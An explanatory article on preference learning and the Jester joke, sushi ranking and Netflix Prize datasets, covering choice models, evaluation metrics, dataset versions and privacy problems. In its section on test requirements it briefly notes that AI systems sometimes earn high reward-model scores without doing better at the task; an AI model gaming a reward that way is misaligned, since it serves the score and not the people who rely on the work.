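# The Jester, Sushi and Netflix Prize Datasets as Tests of Preference Learning, and Their Limits

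## What does it mean to learn preferences, and what must a test of it contain?

Preference learning means fitting a statistical model to people's ratings, rankings or choices to predict which options they prefer. Economists have long used it to forecast how people travel to work. Film services and online shops use it to decide what to recommend, and AI companies use it to train chatbots.

Suppose a woman ranks fatty tuna first among four kinds of sushi, followed by sea urchin, eel and cucumber roll. A system must use this ranking, and what it has learned about other people, to predict whether she prefers ordinary tuna or squid. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) set a task of this form in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. They sampled six items that one person had judged, gave a model the person's order for four of them, and checked whether it could predict the order of the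 other two. Random guessing would get half of these predictions right, so a model has to do better than that to show it has learned something.

### Ratings, rankings and comparisons

A rating is a number that a person gives to one item, such as 4 stars. It records how much the person likes the item, and it lets them rate two items equally. It doesn't record how they use the scale. A 4 is weaker praise from someone who gives nearly everything a 4 or a 5 than from someone who rarely goes above 3. The scale can also be too coarse to record a person's preferences. Anyone who rates ten films on a five-level scale must leave at least five pairs tied, even if they clearly prefer one film in each pair.

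A ranking is one person's ordering of several items from most to least preferred. A ranking of ten kinds of sushi shows which is preferred in each of the 45 pairs, and it does not depend on how people use a rating scale. However, it does not record how strong each preference is. A diner may love her first choice and only tolerate her second, but the ranking shows the same difference between them as between her fifth and sixth. If the ranking allows no ties, she also has to order kinds she likes equally.

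A pairwise comparison records which of two items a person prefers. It holds the least information per answer, but it is easy to give. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that expressing a preference is often far easier than assigning a calibrated score. Again, the record doesn't show how strong the preference is, and it reveals indifference only if the person answers the same question several times and the answers vary.

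Rankings and comparisons also omit the option of choosing nothing. Someone who dislikes raw fish can still rank ten kinds of it, even though she wouldn't order her top choice. A low rating is at least some evidence of this. Choice experiments can address the problem directly by letting people choose nothing, as in the example menu of three brands and "None" in NYU Stern's lecture slides, *Discrete Choice Modeling*. Stanford's textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) lists accept-or-reject answers as a separate type of data, alongside binary rankings and lists.

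Researchers often convert one format into another. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues turned ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated of two items as the preferred one, which discards how strongly the person preferred it. They also turned rankings into ratings by using each item's position as its rating. This adds information about strength of preference that the ranking doesn't contain, because it spaces neighbouring items equally whether or not the person felt the gaps were equal.

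### From scores to choices

People disagree with each other and waver in their own choices, so no single fixed ordering of the items can predict every choice, and the standard models include chance. In a random utility model, each item has a partly random value to a chooser, who picks the item with the highest value. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) describes this as drawing a random value for each item on offer, centred on that item's underlying score, and taking the largest. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) applies the same idea to rankings by drawing a value for every item and sorting the items by those values.

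*The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) distinguishes two interpretations of the randomness in such a model. Early psychologists took choice itself to be random, so that one person facing the same two dishes may choose differently on different days. McFadden, an economist, treated each person's choice as fixed and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about that person. In the sushi task, a woman's earlier judgments ought to help predict whether she will choose tuna or squid if her preference is steady but unknown, but no amount of data will make the prediction certain if she wavers between them.

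The most common model for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every item a score and makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If tuna has a score of 2 and squid a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives tuna a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

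Researchers choose the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. In practice they minimise a penalty, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. With the scores above, a person who picks tuna adds 0.31 to the penalty and a person who picks squid adds 1.31. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores until the total over all comparisons is as small as possible.

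This works whether or not people behave as the formula assumes. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when they do not, the procedure converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, with more weight on the pairs that appear more often in the data. Even the closest model can fit poorly. Suppose two thirds of a population prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, even though the population has a clear majority on each.

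When there are more than two options, the same model is usually called logit. The probability of choosing an item is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to the score of each available item. A random utility model produces this formula when each item's utility is its score plus an independent random term from the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail.

The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to full rankings. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains that the model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks a favourite from the whole list, then a favourite from what is left, and so on. Suppose tuna, squid and cucumber have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Tuna comes first with probability 0.67, and squid then beats cucumber with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of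 about 0.49, the product of the two. With only two items there is a single choice, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

### Red buses and blue buses

Both logit and Plackett-Luce assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means the odds between two options do not change when other options are added or removed. In both models, the odds of A against B depend only on the scores of A and B. This assumption greatly reduces the number of parameters needed. Ten kinds of sushi have 3,628,800 possible orderings, and a model that gave each ordering its own free probability would need nearly that many parameters. Plackett-Luce needs nine, because it has ten scores and one of them can be fixed at zero.

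The standard counterexample concerns a commuter who can go by car or by bus. In the version in Bierlaire's *Nested logit models*, both take the same time, so the logit assigns each a probability of 1/2. If red buses and blue buses are then listed as separate options, all three options have the same score and each gets 1/3. The car's predicted share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the buses differ only in colour. A sensible forecast would leave the car at 1/2 and give each colour of bus 1/4. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the economist Gerard Debreu was the first to point out this problem with close substitutes, in 1960, and McFadden later helped develop models that relax the assumption by grouping similar options.

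The same problem arises with items that are not near-duplicates, because the random parts of the values in a logit are independent of one another. In the model, a person who likes the red bus more than most people do is no more likely than anyone else to like the blue one. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues conclude that the logit assigns the same average value to an item a person has not judged, whatever preferences she has already revealed. A logit fitted to a whole population therefore makes the same prediction about tuna and squid for every diner, including the woman who loves fatty tuna. That prediction may still be right quite often, since some kinds of sushi are more popular than others.

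To use her four judgments, a model has to represent the fact that liking one item goes with liking another. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues do this with a correlated probit, a random utility model whose random parts follow a normal distribution and may be correlated. They also prove that isolated pairwise comparisons cannot reveal these correlations, but records of which item people chose out of three can. For example, if every item beats every other exactly half the time, the pairwise results are the same whether or not tastes are correlated.

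### Borrowing other people's judgments

Collaborative filtering is an older method with the same goal. It predicts a person's ratings from other people's ratings. This assumes that people who agreed with her before will tend to agree with her again. A simple version finds the people whose past ratings are most like hers and averages their ratings of the item in question.

Matrix factorisation, the form of collaborative filtering that became widely known through the Netflix Prize, gives each person and each item a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. If a viewer has the numbers 1.2 and −0.5 and a film has 0.5 and 0.4, the sum is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and a version that starts from an average rating of 3.6 would predict 4.0 stars. The fitting procedure finds the values that best reproduce the known ratings, and nobody decides beforehand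 what they stand for. To order two films, the model predicts a rating for each and ranks the one with the higher rating first.

Chatbot training also uses the Bradley-Terry formula. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers use these judgments to train a reward model, which scores an AI system's outputs, to give the preferred answers higher scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions here, including that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them and that it makes no difference who is judging, and adds that these assumptions often fail. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments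 but is not an input to the reward model. When many different people supply the feedback, their differences are hidden context, and one set of scores has to represent people who disagree, much as with the diners.

### Two ways to keep score

Researchers who predict ratings usually report the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. For predictions of 4, 3 and 5 stars against actual ratings of 5, 3 and 3, the RMSE is √((1 + 0 + 4) / 3) = 1.29 stars. A lower RMSE is better. Because the gaps are squared, one miss of two stars counts as much as four misses of one star.

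Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which a model correctly predicts which item the person preferred. If it is right on 66 pairs out of 100, its accuracy is 0.66.

The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose a viewer gave one film 4 stars and another 3. A model that predicts 3.4 and 3.6 has an RMSE of only 0.6 but puts the films in the wrong order. Another model that predicts 2 and 1 has an RMSE of 2 but gets the order right. The first model is better for displaying predicted ratings, and the second is better for choosing between the films.

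The highest achievable pairwise accuracy can be below 100%. If a person's choices between two items were random in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, with a score difference of 1, even a forecaster who knew the exact scores would be right only 73% of the time. An accuracy of 66% would therefore be close to the maximum for this person, but far below it for someone who always makes the same choice.

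### What a test needs

A test of preference learning needs judgments from real people. Simulated judgments are also useful, because the researcher knows the preferences that produced them. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues began by using a correlated probit to simulate choosers with correlated tastes and no shared favourites. On this data the logit scored 0.50, while the correlated probit, fitted to choices out of three, scored 0.79. The result confirms that the method can recover the structure it assumes, but it doesn't show whether diners or film viewers have that structure.

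The test also needs several judgments from each person. With only one judgment per person, a researcher can learn what is popular but cannot check a prediction about an individual against anything else that person said. The researcher must also withhold some of the judgments during fitting, because a model with enough parameters can reproduce any set of ratings it was fitted to.

There must also be a reason to think that the score bears on the intended use. This requirement is the easiest to forget because a test can run without it. Pukdee and colleagues raise it for reward models. A high reward should ideally go with good downstream performance, but AI systems sometimes earn high rewards without doing any better at the task. A recommender has a milder version of the problem, since it can gain accuracy by correctly ordering two films that the viewer would never watch.

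Three old public datasets are useful for testing preference learning because they contain real people's judgments, and many of those people judged enough items for a researcher to show a model some of their judgments and hide the rest. The datasets are the Jester joke ratings, which Goldberg and colleagues described in 2001, the sushi rankings that Kamishima published in 2003, and the film ratings that Netflix released in 2006 for its Prize. Nobody has to hire experts to write an answer key, because the person who heard a joke is the only authority on whether she found it funny.

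The datasets are real, plentiful and easy to split into training and test sets, but this does not establish that scores on them predict performance on anything beyond jokes, sushi and films. A method that correctly ranks tuna above squid for one person has predicted that person's taste in sushi. A company that wants to keep subscribers watching, or to train a chatbot on people's judgments of its answers, needs to know how well such a result predicts the method's performance on the company's own problem.

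## What do the Jester and sushi datasets contain?

The value of a score on either dataset depends on how the judgments were collected. The Jester ratings come from people who visited a website to read jokes, and the sushi rankings from people who filled in a survey.

### A website that recommends jokes

In *Eigentaste* (2001), Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues asked whether an automated system could recommend a funny joke. They built Jester at the University of California, Berkeley, and put it online in 1998. They chose humour because it is hard to write down what makes a joke funny. Jester uses only visitors' numerical ratings of jokes and doesn't analyse the jokes' text or the visitors' personalities. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) supports the decision not to use the text. It tested whether a numerical summary of each joke's wording could predict its average rating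 in the Jester data, and found a correlation of only 0.21.

A test of personal taste also needs jokes that divide people. GroupLens, an earlier recommender for online discussion groups, had collected ratings from a joke newsgroup where 75% of the jokes received the lowest possible rating. When almost everyone dislikes almost everything, any two people appear to have similar tastes, and a recommender has little to learn. To get more varied ratings, Goldberg and colleagues gathered 40 jokes from friends and newsgroups, tried to avoid highly offensive ones, and asked 80 friends and students to rate them all. They then picked 20 jokes, based on how much each joke's ratings varied and how they correlated, as a "gauge set" for every future visitor to rate first.

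Jester's first public version found the earlier user whose ratings were closest to a new visitor's and used that person's ratings to recommend jokes. It compared each visitor with every earlier user, so it became slower as the site became more popular. Jester had about 150 registered users when Wired News wrote about it on 2 December 1998. Other news sites ran the story, Jester received 41,350 page requests, and it crashed for several days. Version 2.0 opened in March 1999 with 100 jokes, a gauge set of only ten, and a new method called Eigentaste.

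### One visitor's route through Jester

In the summer of 1999, visitors to the Jester site saw one joke at a time, each short enough to fit on one or two screens, with a horizontal bar below it. Clicking on the bar rated the joke between −10 and 10, depending on the position of the click, and brought up the next joke. The bar distinguished about 200 positions, so visitors could rate one joke very slightly above another, which a five-star scale would not allow.

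Every Jester visitor starts by rating the same ten jokes, called the gauge set. Most recommenders of the time let people choose what to rate, so any two people had rated few of the same items. A shared list solves this, but it is controversial for films because people can't easily rate a film they haven't seen. Goldberg and colleagues reply that watching a film can also distort its rating, for instance if the viewer had a bad seat or indigestion. The dispute hardly matters for jokes, since visitors read the whole joke before rating it.

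After the tenth joke, Jester starts recommending jokes. The user rates each one as she reads it and can stop at any time. Because the software chooses these jokes, her ratings of them are not a random sample of her opinions. The ten gauge ratings don't have this problem.

### How Eigentaste turns ten ratings into a recommendation

Eigentaste does most of its computation before a new visitor arrives, using earlier visitors' ratings of the gauge jokes, which everyone rates. From each rating, it subtracts the joke's average rating, then divides the result by the joke's standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread. If a joke has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, a rating of 6 becomes +1.

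The program then applies principal component analysis, a technique that replaces many correlated measurements with a few weighted sums. The weights are set so that the first sum captures as much of the variation between visitors as possible, and the second captures as much as possible of the rest. Goldberg and colleagues kept the first two sums, which captured nearly half of the variation in the ten gauge ratings, although they could not find an intuitive meaning for either in terms of humour.

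The two numbers place each earlier visitor at a point on a plane. The program draws a rectangle around all the points and cuts it into four. It then cuts each piece that touches the centre into four again, and repeats this until there are 40 rectangles. The smallest are near the centre, where most people are. The visitors in each rectangle form a cluster with similar gauge ratings. For each cluster, the program calculates the average rating of each of the other 90 jokes and ranks those jokes from highest to lowest.

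When the woman finishes the gauge set, the program computes her two sums, finds her rectangle and reads its list. This takes the same time however many visitors Jester has had.

Goldberg and colleagues tested this on 18,000 randomly chosen users, split into a training set and a test set. They used the normalised mean absolute error (NMAE), which is the average absolute gap between predicted and actual ratings divided by 20, the length of the scale. Unlike RMSE, NMAE doesn't give extra weight to large errors.

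| Method | Prediction for a joke | NMAE | Average miss in points | Computing time per visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global average | Average rating over all training users | 0.203 | 4.1 | Not given |
| One neighbour | Rating from the most similar user | 0.237 | 4.7 | 350 ms |
| 80 neighbours | Average over the 80 most similar users | 0.187 | 3.7 | 350 ms |
| Eigentaste | Average within the visitor's cluster | 0.187 | 3.7 | 3.2 ms |

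Eigentaste was as accurate as the best neighbour method and took about a hundredth of the time. Copying the ratings of the single most similar person was less accurate than ignoring personal taste, which shows how noisy an individual's ratings are.

Personalising improved accuracy only slightly. Eigentaste's predictions were about a third of a point closer than the global average, on a 20-point scale. Goldberg and colleagues calculate that random guesses with a realistic spread would miss by about 5.6 points. The global average therefore achieves roughly five sixths of Eigentaste's improvement over guessing, without using any information about the visitor.

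Lemire (2005) later made Eigentaste insensitive to how each person uses the scale, such as rating everything high or keeping all ratings close to zero. His version outperformed Eigentaste 2.0 by 20% on Jester, which suggests that some of the original errors came from differences in how people used the rating bar rather than in what they found funny.

### Several datasets called Jester

Two papers that report results "on Jester" may have used ratings from different people on different jokes. The 2001 paper describes about 57,000 users and 2.5 million ratings, and reports an average of 46 ratings per user. At that time, researchers had to email the first author to get the data, and the copy they received covered only the 18,000 users in the paper's experiments.

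The first full release is larger because the site continued to collect ratings. *Jester 1* (kidzik, 2011), a description on the data-sharing site mldata, lists 73,421 users and more than 4.1 million ratings of 100 jokes from April 1999 to May 2003, or about 56 ratings per person. *Lagrangian Inference for Ranking Problems* (2021) uses only the 14,116 users who rated all 100 jokes, nearly a fifth of the total. This leaves no missing ratings, but it restricts the study to people willing to rate all 100.

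*Statistical Inferences of Linear Forms for Noisy Matrix Completion* (2019) lists the Jester release as three files of 24,983, 23,500 and 24,938 users, for a total of 73,421. The first and third numbers are easy to confuse because they differ only in the order of their last two digits.

Many researchers use only the 24,983-user file, in which each person probably rated at least 36 jokes. *The Cold-start Problem* (2021) reports that each person in a file of about 25,000 users rated between 36 and 100, and R Documentation's *Jester dataset (5k sample)* also gives a minimum of 36 for a sample of 5,000 users from the same period. R Documentation's *Jester Dataset*, which describes a copy for the programming language R, reports 1,810,455 ratings from people who each rated 15 or more jokes. This is consistent with a minimum of 36, because anyone who has rated 36 jokes has also rated 15.

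The figure of 15 may be the minimum for the release as a whole. People in the 24,983-user file rated 72 jokes each on average. If people in the 23,500-user file rated about as many, the remaining ratings average only about 24 per person in the 24,938-user file. Many people in that file must then have rated fewer than 36 jokes, and *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts* (2016) would be wrong to say that all 73,421 users rated 36 or more. These descriptions are all second-hand, but anyone who has the file can check the minimum by finding the smallest value in the first column, which gives the number of jokes each person rated.

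The second release covers a later period and more jokes. It holds more than 1.7 million ratings of 150 jokes from 63,974 users, collected between November 2006 and May 2009 (kidzik, 2011, *Jester 2*). That is about 28 ratings per person, half as many as in the first release. By May 2009, the site had stopped showing 22 of the jokes, and its gauge set had eight jokes. The gauge set probably shrank partway through the collection, because the first user in the file rated all ten original gauge jokes, including two that the site later withdrew.

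Other papers report numbers that match neither release. *SimBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can simulate human answers, uses 136 jokes and 7,669 volunteers, with an average of 779 responses per joke, or about 14 per person. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* uses 150 jokes and 11,067 people, who rated a median of about 70 jokes each. In that study, the advantage of collaborative filtering over predicting the average opinion grew from 0.06 with 20 known ratings per person to 0.13 with 100. A method can therefore look better on one version of Jester than on another because it has more ratings per person.

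An unrelated dataset of hand gestures is also named Jester, and Jester scores in video recognition papers come from that dataset.

### Reading a row of Jester

The first release has one row for each person. One row in the sample that kidzik shows begins like this:

| Jokes rated | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 | Joke 5 | Joke 6 | Joke 7 | Joke 8 | Joke 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
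| 48 | 99 | 8.35 | 99 | 99 | 1.8 | 8.16 | −2.82 | 6.21 | 99 |

This person rated 48 of the 100 jokes. They found jokes 2 and 6 very funny, enjoyed joke 8, were lukewarm about joke 5 and mildly disliked joke 7. The value 99 means no rating, so the row doesn't show what they would have thought of jokes 1, 3, 4 and 9. Jokes 5, 7 and 8 belong to the gauge set, and almost all the other rows have ratings for them too.

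Forgetting to remove the 99s produces meaningless results. The five real ratings above average 4.3, but including the four 99s raises the average to 46 on a scale that ends at 10.

The second release has one line for each rating, with a user number, a joke number and the rating. A line with 1, 5 and 0.219 means that user 1 gave joke 5 a rating of 0.219, which is almost neutral. Jokes that a user did not rate have no line, so this format needs no special value for them.

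### Why Kamishima asked people to rank sushi

Kamishima collected the sushi data because he needed rankings from real people to test a form of collaborative filtering that uses rankings instead of scores. He had developed the method at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, where he worked, because of doubts about rating scales. In *Nantonac Collaborative Filtering*, Kamishima (2005) points out that treating scores as ordinary numbers assumes that the steps of a scale are equally far apart and that everyone's scale has the same total length. He argues that scores satisfying both assumptions are generally hard to collect.

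A commercial survey service collected the answers online from 5,000 people in Japan. *Estimation, Prediction, and Assortment Optimization for Markov Chain Choice Models* (2026) describes the first task, in which each person saw ten kinds of sushi on the screen and ranked them. All respondents ranked the same ten, which make up set A:

- shrimp (ebi)
- sea eel (anago)
- tuna (maguro)
- squid (ika)
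- sea urchin (uni)
- salmon roe (ikura)
- egg (tamago)
- fatty tuna (toro)
- tuna roll (tekka-maki)
- cucumber roll (kappa-maki)

*Semi-parametric Order-based Generalized Multivariate Regression* (2016) lists "Sake", which means salmon, instead of salmon roe. The difference matters for models that use features of the items, because salmon and its roe taste very different.

Each person also ranked ten of the hundred kinds of sushi in set B. Kamishima explains that people can sort only about ten items at a time, so ranking all hundred would have been impractical. The survey also collected scores for set B on a five-point scale, so researchers can check whether people's scores agree with their rankings.

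Set A provides far more evidence about each pair of items than set B does. In set A, all 5,000 people ranked tuna against squid. In set B, each kind of sushi appears in an average of 500 of the 5,000 rankings. Each ranking of ten items covers 45 pairs, and the hundred kinds can form 4,950 pairs, so on average only about 45 people ranked any given pair. A researcher can measure how often people prefer tuna to squid almost directly from set A, but has to predict many of the comparisons in set B from sparse data.

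Kamishima hid each person's ranking of set A and tried to predict it from that person's ranking of set B and other people's rankings. The two sets can therefore be used to test whether someone's taste in one group of sushi carries over to another.

### What the rankings leave out

The survey recorded only one ranking of each set from each person. Kamishima therefore had to create short rankings himself to test whether several of them could replace one long one. He picked five or seven items at random from a person's list of ten and kept them in the original order. With one of his methods, two rankings of five items predicted preferences about as well as a full ranking of ten. However, rankings taken from the same list can never contradict each other. A person who ranks sushi on two different days may well change her mind, and the dataset does not record how often this happens.

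The sushi survey had no "no sushi" option, so *Estimation, Prediction, and Assortment Optimization for Markov Chain Choice Models* makes its own assumptions about when customers leave without buying. Its simulation assumes that half of all customers want no sushi. Each of the others follows the ranking of a randomly chosen respondent, but buys only if one of that person's top five or top seven kinds is available. The simulated sales are therefore only partly based on respondents' answers.

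### Reading a row of the sushi data

A row of the set A rankings lists the kinds of sushi from most to least preferred, using a number for each kind. This invented row numbers the ten kinds from 0 to 9 in the order of the list above:

| 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

This person likes fatty tuna best, then ordinary tuna, sea urchin, shrimp, salmon roe, sea eel, squid, tuna roll, egg and cucumber roll. She could be the woman from the opening example, where a system had to predict whether she would choose tuna or squid. Tuna is second in her row and squid is seventh, so the correct prediction is tuna.

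The sushi format is easy to misread after working with Jester. In a Jester row, each column stands for a joke, and the number in it is the person's rating. In a sushi ranking, each number identifies a type of sushi, and its position shows where the person ranked it. Someone who read the 7 at the start of this row as a score for shrimp would get a wrong result and no error message.

### Details about the people and the sushi

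Jester's files contain ratings but no personal details, and *SimBench* lists the volunteers' backgrounds as unknown. The sushi survey did record personal details. *Semi-parametric Order-based Generalized Multivariate Regression* uses each respondent's gender, one of six age bands from 15–19 to 60 and over, the region where they lived longest before age 15, and the region where they live now. A researcher can use these details to try to predict the ranking of someone who hasn't judged any sushi yet. The data also include how long each person took to complete the questionnaire, which *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) uses together with gender and age band.

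Each kind of sushi has a description too. *LLM-SAA* (2026), which asks language models to estimate how people's preferences vary, gives the models these details:

- whether the sushi is a roll
- whether it is seafood
- which of 12 ingredient groups it belongs to
- how heavy it tastes
- how often people eat it
- how widely available it is
- its price

Two of these scales run in opposite directions. In the coding that *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* describes, 0 means a heavy or oily taste, while 3 means that people eat the sushi frequently. A researcher who assumed that higher numbers always mean "more" would read a preference for oily sushi as a preference for light sushi.

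The sushi survey collected demographic data to study geographical patterns in preferences, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (2022) looked for such a pattern in set A by comparing 3,448 respondents from eastern Japan with 1,552 from the west. It plotted how typical each ranking was of the east against how typical it was of the west. The points from the two regions overlapped substantially, and the paper concludes that the known east–west difference in food preferences doesn't show up in the choice of these ten kinds of sushi. But this measure could miss a difference that affects only one or two kinds, because it scores whole rankings.

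Other divisions between respondents are easier to find. *Uncovering and Displaying the Coherent Groups of Rank Data* (2021) grouped respondents by their rankings alone. The two groups it lists first differ mainly in how they rank a few kinds of sushi, including sea urchin.

### The PrefLib copy

Many researchers find the sushi data through PrefLib, an online library of preference data. PrefLib's *Sushi Data* (2014) divides it into three main files, which hold the rankings of set A, the rankings of set B and the scores from 0 to 4 for set B. Only the scores allow ties.

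Kamishima describes each person in set B as ranking ten of the 100 kinds of sushi. PrefLib's description of the file could suggest that each person ranked all 100, but its extension, "soi", stands for "strict orders, incomplete", which is consistent with Kamishima's account.

PrefLib also says that it converted the original data incorrectly, corrected the files in January 2016 and asked users to download them again. Results from an older PrefLib copy may therefore not match results from Kamishima's own files. His licence allows any research use but forbids redistribution without permission, so PrefLib now sends people to his website for the data.

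*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* gives 2016 for the sushi data, but people must have answered the survey by 2005, because Kamishima was already using their answers in experiments by then.

| Dataset | People | Items | Judgments per person | Format | Years | Known personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jester in the 2001 paper | About 57,000 | 100 jokes | 46 ratings on average | Ratings from −10 to 10 | From March 1999 | None |
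| Jester, first full release | 73,421 | 100 jokes | About 56 ratings on average | Ratings from −10 to 10 | April 1999 to May 2003 | None |
| Jester, 24,983-user file (part of the first release) | 24,983 | 100 jokes | About 72 ratings on average, probably at least 36 | Ratings from −10 to 10 | April 1999 to May 2003 | None |
| Jester, second release | 63,974 | 150 jokes | About 28 ratings on average | Ratings from −10 to 10 | November 2006 to May 2009 | None |
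| Sushi, set A | 5,000 | 10 kinds | One ranking of all ten | Ranking without ties | Published in 2003 | Gender, age band, childhood region, current region, time taken |
| Sushi, set B | 5,000 | 100 kinds | One ranking of ten kinds, plus scores | Ranking without ties, and scores from 0 to 4 | Published in 2003 | Same as set A |

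## What does the Netflix Prize dataset contain, and why was it withdrawn?

Netflix rented DVDs by post, and its subscribers rated films so that it could recommend others to them. On 2 October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million of these ratings and offered $1 million to the first team that could predict a hidden set of ratings 10% more accurately than its own software, Cinematch. A team won this contest, the Netflix Prize, in 2009. By March 2010, Netflix had cancelled a planned sequel because of a regulator's inquiry and a lawsuit over subscribers' privacy.

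### A table that is almost empty

Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, describe the data as a table with a row for each of 480,189 subscribers and a column for each of 17,770 films. The table has about 8.5 billion cells, of which 100,480,507 (1.18%) contain a rating, compared with about 56% in the first full release of Jester.

Each rating is a whole number of stars from 1 to 5, with the date the subscriber gave it. In an invented example, subscriber 204,118 gave film 5,310 four stars on 14 March 2005. The ratings date from October 1998 to December 2005. Netflix also supplied each film's title and year of release, but nothing else about the subscribers.

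The ratings are concentrated on a few films and a few people. Nearly half of the subscribers rated *Miss Congeniality*, the most-rated film, while the least-rated film has only three ratings. The 1,000 most-rated films account for 62.5% of the ratings. The average subscriber rated 209 films, and five people rated more than 10,000 each. *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009), written by three of the contest's winners, reports that the most common number of ratings per subscriber is only 19. A model therefore has very little evidence about many of the subscribers, even though it has plenty about popular films.

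Netflix said it chose the subscribers at random, but Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, doubt that it drew them from all its customers. Most people rate few films or none, so a random sample of customers should contain more people with one rating than with two, more with two than with three, and so on. The released data don't follow this pattern below about 20 ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov infer that Netflix sampled people with more than 20 ratings and then deleted some films, which left some of them with fewer. If so, the data leave out subscribers who seldom rated anything.

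To protect privacy, Netflix replaced names with numbers and said that it had also altered some records by deleting ratings, inserting false ones and changing dates. Narayanan and Shmatikov checked this by asking acquaintances for their real rating histories, and found the records of two of them in the dataset. One person's record differed from the original in 1 of 306 ratings, and the other's in 5 of 229. Some of those differences may be there because the subscribers later changed their ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov couldn't tell how many dates Netflix had changed or how many ratings it had deleted. In this small sample, the altered ratings are too few to have much effect on a test of prediction.

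### Why Netflix hid two sets of ratings

Contestants received a training set of ratings, part of which was marked as the probe set. They also received 2,817,131 subscriber-film pairs without ratings, and had to predict how many stars each subscriber had given the film. Netflix had secretly divided these pairs into a quiz set and a test set.

| Set | Ratings | Visible to contestants | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
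| Training, without probe | 99,072,112 | Yes | Fitting a model |
| Probe | 1,408,395 | Yes | Checking a model before submitting predictions |
| Quiz | 1,408,342 | No | Scores on the public leaderboard |
| Test | 1,408,789 | No | Deciding who won |

Netflix randomly split one pool of ratings into the probe, quiz and test sets, so a method should perform about equally well on each. It built this pool from recent ratings because predicting what subscribers would like next was more useful to it than explaining their old ratings. The pool holds an average of 8.8 ratings per subscriber, and Narayanan and Shmatikov report that no subscriber contributes more than nine ratings to the hidden data. Both figures are consistent with taking each subscriber's last nine ratings.

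Under this rule, someone who rated 10,000 films counts about as much in the final score as someone who rated 30, despite supplying hundreds of times more training data. The hidden ratings are also harder to predict. Feuerverger and colleagues report that using each film's average rating as the prediction gives an RMSE of 1.0104 on the training set and 1.0540 on the quiz set. This is likely because the quiz set gives more weight to later ratings and to people who rated few films.

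Teams could submit predictions once a day, and Netflix published the RMSE of each submission on the quiz set, one of the two hidden sets. Teams could learn a little about the hidden ratings from each score. For example, a team could submit predictions from several methods separately and use the scores to decide how much weight to give each method in a combined prediction. The winners did this as part of their final blend. Weights chosen this way might fit the quiz ratings better than other ratings, so Netflix awarded the prize based on the test set, for which it gave no feedback. Contestants didn't know which pairs belonged to which set.

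### Three years for a tenth of a star

| Method or milestone | RMSE on quiz set | RMSE on test set |
|---|---|---|
| Each film's average rating | 1.0540 | Not given |
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | 0.9525 |
| Simon Funk's matrix factorisation | 0.8914 | Not given |
| Winner of the 2007 Progress Prize | 0.8712 | Not given |
| Winner of the 2008 Progress Prize | 0.8616 | Not given |
| Target for the $1 million | 0.8563 | 0.8572 |
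| BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, the winner | 0.8554 | 0.8567 |
| The Ensemble, the runner-up | 0.8553 | 0.8567 |

Cinematch's error was nearly 10% lower than that of the film averages, and the prize required a further 10% reduction. Feuerverger and colleagues explain that Cinematch normally drew on other data, presumably including information about customers, which substantially improved its accuracy. Netflix trained it without these data for the contest. The 10% target was therefore measured against a less accurate system than the one subscribers were using.

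Much of the progress came early, from a simple method. Brandyn Webb, who used the name Simon Funk, was the first contestant to publish a way of applying matrix factorisation to the data. His score of 0.8914 on the quiz set was more than three fifths of the way from Cinematch's score to the winners'. The remaining improvement took much more work. Three groups merged to form the winning team, and one of them, BigChaos, lists 101 separate sets of predictions in its report.

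Blending helps because different methods make different mistakes. If a subscriber gave a film 4 stars and two methods predict 3.5 and 4.3, their average of 3.9 is closer than either. Töscher and colleagues therefore trained methods one after another and stopped training each when it most improved the blend with the earlier ones, even if more or less training would have lowered that method's own RMSE. Some of their corrections used small details, such as the average length of the titles a subscriber had rated or the percentage of those titles that contained a number.

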